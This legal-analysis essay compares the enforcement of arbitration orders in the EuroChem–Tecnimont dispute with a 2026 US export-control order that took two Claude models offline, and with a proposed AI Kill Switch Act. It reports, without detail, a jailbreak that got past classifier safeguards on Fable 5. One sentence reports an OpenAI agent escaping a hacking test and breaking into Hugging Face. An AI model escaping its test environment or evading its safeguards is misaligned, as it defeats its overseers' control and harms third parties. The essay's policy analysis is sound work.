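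This ruling exposed a gap in the Act. Sections 41 and 42 then covered only orders of "the tribunal", and no section mentioned emergency arbitrators. A court could therefore refuse a party relief because an emergency arbitrator was available, and the party could then win an order from that arbitrator but have no clear way to enforce it. Future Retail's argument that an emergency arbitrator is not a tribunal would have been serious in London too.

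The Arbitration Act 2025 closed the gap by inserting section 41A, which applies to arbitrations begun on or after 1 August 2025. If a party disobeys an emergency arbitrator without sufficient cause, the arbitrator can make a peremptory order, and a court can enforce it under section 42. Section 41A applies only if the parties agreed to rules that provide for an emergency arbitrator. Enforcement also still requires two orders and a court hearing, which gives a determined party time to do what the arbitrator has forbidden.

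### What the tribunal ordered and what EuroChem did

In June 2020, EuroChem North-West-2, a Russian company in the EuroChem group, hired Tecnimont and its Russian subsidiary, MT Russia, to build a fertiliser plant in Russia's Leningrad Region. The contracts provided for ICC arbitration in London. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU imposed sanctions on Andrey Melnichenko, a Russian businessman. An English judge later found that he controls EuroChem North-West-2. The contractors suspended work, EuroChem ended the contracts, and the contractors began an arbitration in August 2022. EuroChem counterclaimed about €1 billion and took part in the arbitration for three years.

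EuroChem changed its approach after 31 July 2025, when the High Court rejected its claim against two banks that had issued bonds to secure the contractors' work. The judge held that EU sanctions made the bonds unenforceable. On 2 September, EuroChem sued MT Russia in Moscow for the money it was already claiming in London, and it later added Tecnimont to the case. It relied on a Russian law that gives Russian commercial courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes related to sanctions (Joshi, *Bombay High Court dismisses EuroChem appeal in ₹19,500-crore Tecnimont dispute*). The law can override an agreement to arbitrate abroad.

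On the same day, the tribunal directed EuroChem to ask the Moscow court to put the case on hold. EuroChem did ask, but the court listed a hearing anyway. The tribunal could not give orders to the court EuroChem had chosen.

On 2 October, EuroChem asked a court in St Petersburg to forbid the contractors to continue the arbitration. Over the next week, the tribunal ordered EuroChem three times to drop these applications, but EuroChem did not comply. On 13 October, the tribunal made a peremptory order requiring EuroChem to withdraw the Moscow and St Petersburg cases immediately and to prove by 16 October that it had done so. The contractors applied to the High Court on 17 October.

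The court stage took 35 days. Because EuroChem was in Russia, the contractors needed a judge's permission to serve the papers abroad. They got it on 29 October, along with a date for an expedited hearing. The same day, without telling them, EuroChem asked the Moscow court to seize about €103 million of the contractors' money and property, and the court agreed the next day. The tribunal ordered EuroChem to have the seizure lifted, then made two more peremptory orders in November, again without result.

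Butcher heard the contractors' application on 21 November and ruled the same day. He ordered EuroChem to withdraw its Russian cases and have the seizure lifted, and he attached a formal warning that disobedience could be punished as contempt. His order came 39 days after the tribunal's first peremptory order. Getting from an arbitrator's order to a court order had taken Amazon 100 days in Delhi and Microsoft seven days in Manhattan.

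Six days later, the Moscow court awarded EuroChem damages worth about US$2.19 billion. On 10 December, the St Petersburg court forbade the contractors to continue the arbitration and threatened penalties that the contractors estimated at about €860 million.

### Why section 42 covered the order

EuroChem appealed, arguing that section 42 did not cover *anti-suit* orders, which forbid a party from suing in another court. The law firm White & Case's *Anti-suit kit bag* (2026) describes the case as probably the first in which an English court enforced such an order through section 42.

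The argument depended on section 41(1), which deals with parties that fail to do something "necessary for the proper and expeditious conduct of the arbitration". EuroChem argued that this phrase limited every peremptory order. Suing in Moscow might break the original promise to arbitrate, it said, but had nothing to do with how the parties conducted the arbitration in London. It said the contractors should instead have asked for an injunction under section 37 of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which gives the court a general power to grant one.

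EuroChem had some support for this from the UK Supreme Court. In *AES Ust-Kamenogorsk* (2013), Lord Mance observed that an injunction against foreign proceedings protects the promise not to sue elsewhere, and is not granted "for the purposes of and in relation to arbitral proceedings", the words that govern section 44.

The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on 18 December, and Popplewell gave the reasons on 13 January 2026. Section 41(5) applies when a party disobeys "any order or directions", with no exception for orders about foreign lawsuits. Section 40 also treats obedience to the tribunal as necessary for the proper conduct of an arbitration, so EuroChem would lose even if section 41(1) did impose a limit. EuroChem's lawyer called this reasoning circular. It does leave the phrase in section 41(1) with little effect, but that follows from how Parliament worded section 40.

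Popplewell would have reached the same result without section 40. He thought an order against a lawsuit meant to halt an arbitration obviously helps the arbitration proceed. Even a lawsuit that duplicates the claim can use up the money and time a party needs for the arbitration. *AES* was about the original promise not to sue elsewhere, whereas the contractors were enforcing a separate duty to obey the tribunal.

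Popplewell also relied on the new section 41A, which has no equivalent of section 41(1). He considered it absurd that, on EuroChem's reading, an emergency arbitrator could make an enforceable anti-suit order one day but a full tribunal appointed the next day could not.

EuroChem had also told Butcher that an injunction would be useless, because its management would follow Russian law and Russian courts would not enforce an English order. It added that Russia might prosecute its directors if they obeyed. Butcher found no real risk of prosecution and noted that courts seldom give much weight to a prediction that a defendant will disobey. If they did, a defendant could avoid an injunction by saying it would ignore the order.

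He also thought that a company that resists an injunction probably expects to be constrained by it. EuroChem, for example, was then appealing in the case about the bank bonds and might not want to be in breach of another English order. But EuroChem did not comply, and it later abandoned every ground of that appeal except costs.

EuroChem nevertheless asked Butcher to suspend his order during its appeal. He refused, because a company that had no intention of obeying the order would lose nothing if it remained in force.

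### The proceedings in India and Malaysia

EuroChem then tried to collect on the Moscow judgment elsewhere. On 9 December 2025, the tribunal ordered it not to enforce the judgment in any country. On 22 December, EuroChem began a case in the Bombay High Court to enforce the judgment, and asked that court to freeze Tecnimont's Indian assets in the meantime. In January, it served papers for a similar freeze in Malaysia.

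The contractors requested another peremptory order on 5 January 2026. The tribunal made it on 8 January and gave EuroChem until 4 pm the next day to comply. On 9 February, the day before a hearing in India, Moulder (2026) enforced the order under section 42 in *Tecnimont SpA & Anor v LLC Eurochem North-West-2 (Russia)*. EuroChem did not take part in the hearing of the application.

The contractors also wanted an injunction under section 37 against any future attempt to enforce the Russian judgments. Without it, they would need a new peremptory order each time EuroChem sued in another country. Moulder refused because, under the Act, parties should normally go to the tribunal first, and this tribunal had just acted within three days. Her approach respects the parties' choice of arbitrators, but most of the delay came after the tribunal had acted, in the 32 days between its peremptory order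 and the court's.

EuroChem disobeyed Moulder's order too and pressed on in both countries.

### Where the court's power ends

The tribunal had authority under the ICC rules, acted within days, and made orders that EuroChem had a legal duty to obey at once. But it had no way to penalise EuroChem for disobeying, and English judges turned out to have little more power to do so. No one in London could end the lawsuits, because that required EuroChem to withdraw them or the Russian courts to dismiss them.

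An English judge can punish contempt by fining a company, seizing what it owns in England, or imprisoning a director who comes there, but has no officers to send to a company's headquarters in Russia. The contractors applied on 28 January 2026 to have EuroChem punished. Henshaw (2026), recounting the dispute five months later in *Maire v Eurochem North-West*, mentions the application but no penalty. A regulator that orders a model taken offline would have the same difficulty enforcing its order if the developer's staff, money and servers were all abroad.

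Russia had far more power over the contractors, because one of them, MT Russia, had its business there. The contractors described the threatened penalties as an existential danger to MT Russia. In January 2026, the Russian authorities arrested its general director at the time, after EuroChem made criminal complaints about payments that were also at issue in the arbitration.

By contrast, EuroChem's Swiss parent, EuroChem Group AG, had settled the contractors' application against it by the November hearing by agreeing to a court order. On 9 December, the tribunal ordered the parent to make the Russian subsidiary stop enforcing the Moscow judgment. Three days later, another company bought the subsidiary, at least on paper. The contractors say Melnichenko ultimately owns the buyer also. After the sale, the tribunal could no longer rely on the Swiss parent to control the subsidiary.

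A faster court would probably not have changed the outcome. Tecnimont's parent, Maire, had guaranteed the contractors' work but had not signed the arbitration agreement. When EuroChem sued Maire in Moscow in March 2026, Maire went straight to the High Court. It filed its claim on 20 April and won a temporary injunction three days later and a final one on 19 June. EuroChem did not withdraw its case, and in November a Moscow court awarded more than 171 billion roubles against Maire, according to Vedomosti's *Суд взыскал с итальянской Maire более 171 млрд рублей в пользу «Еврохима»* (2026).

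The contractors did better outside Russia. In December 2025, Maire announced that Tecnimont had obtained immediately enforceable protective measures worth €1.1 billion against EuroChem, with the tribunal's permission. On 8 June 2026, the Bombay High Court refused to freeze Tecnimont's Indian assets. EuroChem had argued that Indian law presumes a foreign court competent until trial. Joshi reports that two appeal judges rejected that argument on 29 October and held that a party can rebut the presumption before trial.

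Tecnimont's law firm, McDermott (2026), says that the first Bombay judge took note of the tribunal's and the English court's orders, which EuroChem had not disclosed. How much they influenced her is uncertain. Another law firm, Linklaters, attributes her doubts about the Moscow court's competence to the arbitration agreement and EuroChem's participation in the arbitration. She could have relied on both without an English injunction. She also applied Indian law in refusing the freeze and did not enforce Butcher's order or Moulder's. EuroChem can still try to enforce the Moscow judgment at a full trial in Bombay.

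The London tribunal ruled on the main dispute on 28 August 2026. According to ChemXplore's *MAIRE (Tecnimont) wins ICC Phase 1 award finding EuroChem's K2 termination wrongful*, it held that the contractors had lawfully suspended work, awarded them about €260 million and rejected EuroChem's counterclaims. Because this ruling is an award, the contractors can seek to enforce it in any New York Convention country where EuroChem has assets. Russia is one of those countries, but Henshaw accepted expert evidence that its courts will not enforce awards that give effect to Western sanctions. The tribunal has yet to decide whether to order EuroChem to withdraw the Russian cases permanently, and ChemXplore expects that decision in the first half of 2027.

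## The June 2026 US order that took two Claude models offline

EuroChem could ignore English judges because it was in Russia, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is in San Francisco. Anthropic obeyed within hours when the US Commerce Department restricted its two newest models on the evening of 12 June 2026. The restrictions covered only exports and foreigners' access, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the restrictions eighteen days later, before any judge had ruled on whether they were lawful.

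### Three days on the market

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is the public version. Smaller AI systems called *classifiers* check its conversations, block requests that look like hacking attempts, and pass them to a less capable model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend software and networks against attack.

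Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch days earlier, according to people close to the matter cited in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report reprinted in the Irish Times. Anthropic did not need that approval, because an executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government, with no mechanism for stopping a release.

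Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

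Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main instruction, which required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

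Anthropic flew a technical team to Washington that weekend, and its staff met Commerce officials on Monday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been available for three days before it went offline, returned worldwide the next day after an absence of nearly nineteen days.

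### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sensitive goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the United States. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, usually apply to everyone who trades in a listed item. But BIS can also inform a single company, in what lawyers call an *"is informed" letter*, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a US regulation, and BIS does not publish it. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

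Lutnick made it a crime to give foreigners access to the models without a licence, but he did not order Anthropic to shut anything down. He left the company to work out how to comply.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence because of "an unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

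Neither ground fits the order well. Section 744.22(b) concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including a Canadian working in Ohio. The law firm Mayer Brown calls that scope unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

The difficulty with the second ground is procedural. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P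 Global, 2026). He explained that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the process used for licences. His explanation may answer the members' question under section 744.22(b), but not under the Act.

Anthropic had no right to a hearing before the letter took effect, and only weak rights afterwards. The statute, published by Govinfo as *Title 50—War and National Defense*, exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge a federal agency in court.

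The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has its own appeal procedure, set out in Part 756, which gives a company 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. The order remains in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay, which would put it on hold. The Under Secretary must decide the appeal "within a reasonable time", and that decision is final. In June, the Under Secretary was Kessler. If the procedure covers a letter that the Commerce Secretary himself signed, Kessler would have been reviewing his own superior's decision.

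### Whether using a model remotely is an export

A licence requirement of this kind can apply only to an export, a re-export or a transfer. But Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its users don't receive a copy. When a lawyer in Toronto types a question, Anthropic's system sends back an answer and the weights stay where they were. This raises the question of whether Anthropic has exported anything.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government had a plausible case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes control over a model's weights, its outputs, and any use of it. The weights are the easiest to bring under the export regulations, which cover intangible technology as well as goods. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's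 home country. Commerce could therefore restrict foreign employees at Anthropic who work with the weights. This argument does not apply to customers, who never see the weights.

The models' answers might also count as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer that helps someone build such software could therefore be technology itself, and Anthropic does release answers to users. However, Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models, not on particular kinds of answer. According to Mayer Brown, he also did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary for.

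Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates that Commerce would rely on *distillation* to argue that access itself is an export. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model gains some of the first model's abilities, although no one has transferred the weights. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If distillation works well enough, a foreign laboratory with an ordinary account can obtain much of what export controls on the weights would protect.

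The blog essay replies by citing how BIS treats ordinary software. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and convert it into *object code*, which computers run. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that access to a model likewise should not count as an export just because the model could be distilled. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

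The comparison with object code is less persuasive if distillation is cheap and common, as Anthropic's own warnings suggest. But distillation requires asking a model a very large number of questions, so the risk of it would more easily justify limits on heavy or suspicious use than a ban on every foreign customer.

The strongest evidence against Commerce is its own past advice. Mayer Brown points to BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

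Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls. They infer from the bill that existing law does not cover remote access. The Supreme Court of India rejected a similar inference in Amazon's case, where Future relied on a proposal that Parliament had not adopted. Legislators sometimes propose to spell out a power that officials already have, so the bill is weaker evidence than the BIS opinions.

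Anthropic might have had another defence, since the regulations exempt software that its owner has already made widely available. The essay also considers whether the government could have used sanctions law, which it has applied to some cloud services for Russia. But that law protects "informational materials", and the Treasury, which administers sanctions, has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

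If these arguments are right, Commerce had a fairly strong case for restricting foreign employees' access to the weights but a weak one for restricting foreign customers. The customers mattered far more in practice, because the jailbreak was dangerous only if the public could use it.

### Whether the jailbreak was serious

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the government "reluctantly" imposed controls and wanted to lift them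 as soon as the company fixed the flaw. He called the result of the jailbreak a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, gives a very different account. It says the company had seen the technique reveal a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also says officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases of advanced models.

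The company said on 30 June that it had tested several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that they found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers very little.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, also concluded that they involved defensive security work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks and that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be able to do similar things.

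Sacks and Anthropic may both be partly right. Sacks mainly complained of a refusal, while Anthropic mainly disputed how serious the finding was. A company that considered a flaw trivial could easily have refused to withdraw its newest product over it. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Amodei to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which supports Sacks. The person close to Anthropic who spoke to the Financial Times said the company had not received detailed concerns before the order, but officials could have made the request without giving details.

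The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the flaw was, partly because the government has offered so little. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked who had done the analysis, he referred to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That account is hard to reconcile with an order that treated the original safeguards as inadequate, but strong safeguards can still have one dangerous flaw, and the centre's view is known only from Anthropic's summary.

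Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also block more harmless programming requests. Sacks could fairly say that the order had produced the fix he had asked for. Anthropic's customers face more interruptions to their work, and whether they are safer depends on which side was right about the flaw.

### Why Anthropic obeyed

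Anthropic thought the order was unjustified and had respectable arguments that it was also unlawful. It could have left Fable 5 running and made those arguments in court. But anyone who wilfully violates an export-control order can go to prison for up to 20 years, according to the penalty provisions on govinfo, and the letter was addressed to Amodei personally.

The criminal fine of up to $1 million would be negligible for a company valued at $965 billion, but the civil penalties could be much larger. For each violation, Commerce can impose $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If it counted every foreign customer as a separate violation, a million customers would expose Anthropic to at least $300 billion in penalties. Commerce would be unlikely to impose that much, but it can also forbid a company to export anything else that needs a licence.

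Commerce could not have imposed any of these punishments by letter. Prison requires a criminal conviction, and a civil penalty requires notice and an opportunity for a formal hearing. Anthropic would therefore have had a hearing only after disobeying, and whether its executives went to prison would have depended on how a court interpreted "export".

In arbitration, Yahoo risked contempt only after a judge had confirmed the emergency arbitrator's award. By contrast, a company that ignores an "is informed" letter is breaking the law even before a judge rules, and if it loses in court, the authorities can punish it for the whole time it ignored the letter.

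Anthropic also had commercial reasons to cooperate. It had recently filed confidentially to go public, and a long fight with the government could have put off investors. It was already in court over its dispute with the Pentagon. Officials were offering a quicker resolution. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that officials promised to lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their security concerns. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

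The company had also said publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe models. It objected that this power should come from a statute with a transparent and fair process. Even if the letter was flawed, defying the first government that tried to use such a power would have been awkward.

### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter still allowed Anthropic to serve American citizens and permanent residents in the United States. Blocking internet addresses outside the country would not have been enough to comply, since the order also covered foreigners inside it. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the only quick way to be sure of complying was to cut off everyone.

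Taking the models offline was technically easy because Anthropic and the cloud companies that offer its models controlled all the servers, and Fable 5's weights were not available to download.

The order cut off many users whom the government had no reason to fear. Wingrove and Metz report that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing to find weaknesses in their own software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating both models when it lost access. Toner called export controls "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose, because they cut off allies just when those allies were supposed to be using the model for defence.

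The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. After two weeks, Lutnick's second letter partly corrected this by restoring the foreign employees' access to Mythos 5.

The second letter was also much easier to obey. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its terms, which let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic knows which organisations are its customers, even if it does not know the nationality of every user. If Lutnick had started with such a list, many of the defenders in Project Glasswing might have kept their access throughout. Drawing it up would have required him to talk to Anthropic before acting.

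### Legion LegalTech v United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued the federal government in Washington, DC, on 23 June, eleven days after the order. Its drafting and case-management software for lawyers is built on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it while the case continued. Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit and, when asked about it, referred to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership.

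Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions statute. According to the Harvard essay, Legion treated access to Fable 5 as informational material, which the sanctions statute protects.

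The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act faced an obstacle because Congress had exempted export controls from most of that law. US courts can still stop officials who exceed the powers Congress gave them, but such claims are harder to win. The government could also have shown the judge classified evidence in private, leaving Legion to argue against material it had not seen.

Legion's legal arguments look stronger than its case for urgent relief. To get a preliminary injunction, it would have had to show that it was likely to suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, much as an applicant for an interim measure must. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company can't recover competitive ground lost during a suspension. But Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, and Legion's competitors lost it too. Legion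 could also still use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect.

The court decided neither question because Legion dropped the lawsuit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". US courts sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and each occurrence is too short to litigate. Legion did not continue the case to seek such a ruling, so Commerce can send another letter without a judgment against its reading of "export".

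### An enforceable order with no hearing

The US Commerce Department did not face the arbitrators' problem of delay and noncompliance. It acted three days after Fable 5's release, and Anthropic complied the same evening. Amazon, by contrast, waited 100 days for a court to enforce its emergency arbitration order.

When arbitrators make an order without hearing the other side, they must hear that side promptly afterwards, and the order soon lapses. Lutnick's letter was immediately enforceable with criminal penalties, had no expiry date, and did not require anyone impartial to hear Anthropic. Under SIAC's 14-day limit, the letter would have lapsed on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for selected users.

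Amazon also had to promise to pay damages if its emergency order proved wrong, but the government does not have to make such a promise when it issues an "is informed" letter. Anthropic and its customers bore the cost of the shutdown, and would have done so even if the jailbreak had proved harmless.

National security can justify acting before a hearing. If the jailbreak really had given any user the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, arguing for two weeks first would have given attackers two weeks to use it. Even so, a hearing should follow soon afterwards. India's Supreme Court thought a day was too short for Future to answer Amazon's petition. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes, and that was time to comply with the order rather than respond to it.

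The government and Anthropic settled the dispute by bargaining, without a hearing, while the government had the power to keep Anthropic's models offline. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with its testers, and supply computing power for its research. Some of this extended existing cooperation, and Anthropic may have wanted to do it anyway. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the restrictions and the list of approved users. After he lifted the controls, Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

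The order also affected other developers. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would initially release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners, as the administration had requested. In July, a member of the House committee asked Kessler how the government could compel the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary framework. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

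Three days after the order, Rozenshtein argued that Congress should set the standards and procedure if the government intends to switch advanced models on and off. Earlier in June, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models after an independent assessment, with protection against political favouritism. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give the government explicit power to order a shutdown.

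## The AI Kill Switch Act: a proposed power to order a shutdown

Congress has never passed a law designed for shutting down a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls instead in June 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown directly, and the order would bind the company at once. But the department could issue an order only after something had gone wrong, and it probably could not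 have issued one in either of the cases the sponsors cite.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies only to expensive systems and large businesses. It covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model could also qualify, so a shutdown order might apply to third parties over whom an arbitrator would have no power. The bill exempts anyone who runs or provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

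The revenue test may leave out the newest models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million has to come from a single model, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. The sponsors probably meant to count all of a company's large models together, but the text refers only to revenue from "such technology".

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, could fix this. It would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, taking into account what a system can do and how its developer makes the weights available. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger and that CISA would have too much discretion. These objections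 are hard to satisfy together, since a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models unless an official can adjust it.

CISA would also have to make rules requiring each company to keep a working means of shutdown. A company would need to be able to stop *inference* (running a model to produce answers), cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. When writing the rules, CISA would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. A company that breaks the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

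Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. Officials might not know about the emergency until then, so reporting could be the slowest stage, though the victim may speak up sooner. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in the week before the bill was introduced, and OpenAI's models only later turned out to be responsible.

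### The emergency order and its timetable

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining, through CISA, that a *covered incident* has occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement or a judge's approval. The order could require any of the shutdown steps, as long as the action is proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

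The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm as soon as practicable that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance, by inspecting the company's premises if necessary. An arbitral tribunal, by contrast, has no inspectors and usually learns of disobedience from the opposing party.

If the Secretary orders a model offline at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. If it uses all of that time, the Secretary has until noon the following Monday to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The request does not put the order on hold, so the model could be offline for a week while the company waits for a decision from the same official who ordered the shutdown.

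This is still better for the company than the Commerce Department's appeal procedure, whose only deadline for a decision is "within a reasonable time". Treating silence as refusal also stops officials from leaving a company waiting indefinitely, but it lets them reject a request without giving reasons. The Secretary must report the determination behind the order to Congress, but the bill does not expressly require any explanation to the company.

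The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies. It has 60 days from the order to file, and the text does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first. Anthropic had no such clear route to a court in June.

The bill sets no deadline for the judges to rule and does not specify whether they can put the order on hold (a "stay") while they consider the case, though US appeals courts normally can. A company would probably ask for a stay on the first day and have to meet much the same test as for a preliminary injunction. Without a stay, its system could be offline for months. The order has no expiry date, and the bill contains no procedure for lifting it once the company has fixed the problem.

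### What happens if a company refuses

Punishing a company for refusing a shutdown order would take longer than issuing the order. Homeland Security could fine the company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed, but only after giving it reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In setting the amount, the department would have to consider how culpable the company was and whether it tried in good faith to comply.

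Whether that is enough depends on how much revenue the model brings in. For a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue test, the maximum is almost fifteen times the model's daily revenue. A company making $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum and keep most of that revenue. The public body in the ICC case let a daily penalty grow rather than obey, and a developer that expected to win in the D.C. Circuit might do the same.

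The government would need a judge to overcome a refusal like that, as Florida already does in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue in a federal district court for "appropriate relief", even before a violation, if one seems imminent. That relief would presumably include an injunction, and a company that ignored it would risk contempt of court. Yahoo faced the same risk once Judge Patterson had confirmed the emergency award. The government would normally also have to sue to collect an unpaid penalty.

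A company could also contest the penalty hearing itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the federal securities regulator could not fine people for fraud in its own hearings, because defendants were entitled to a jury. It is unclear whether that reasoning would extend to a new duty to switch off a model.

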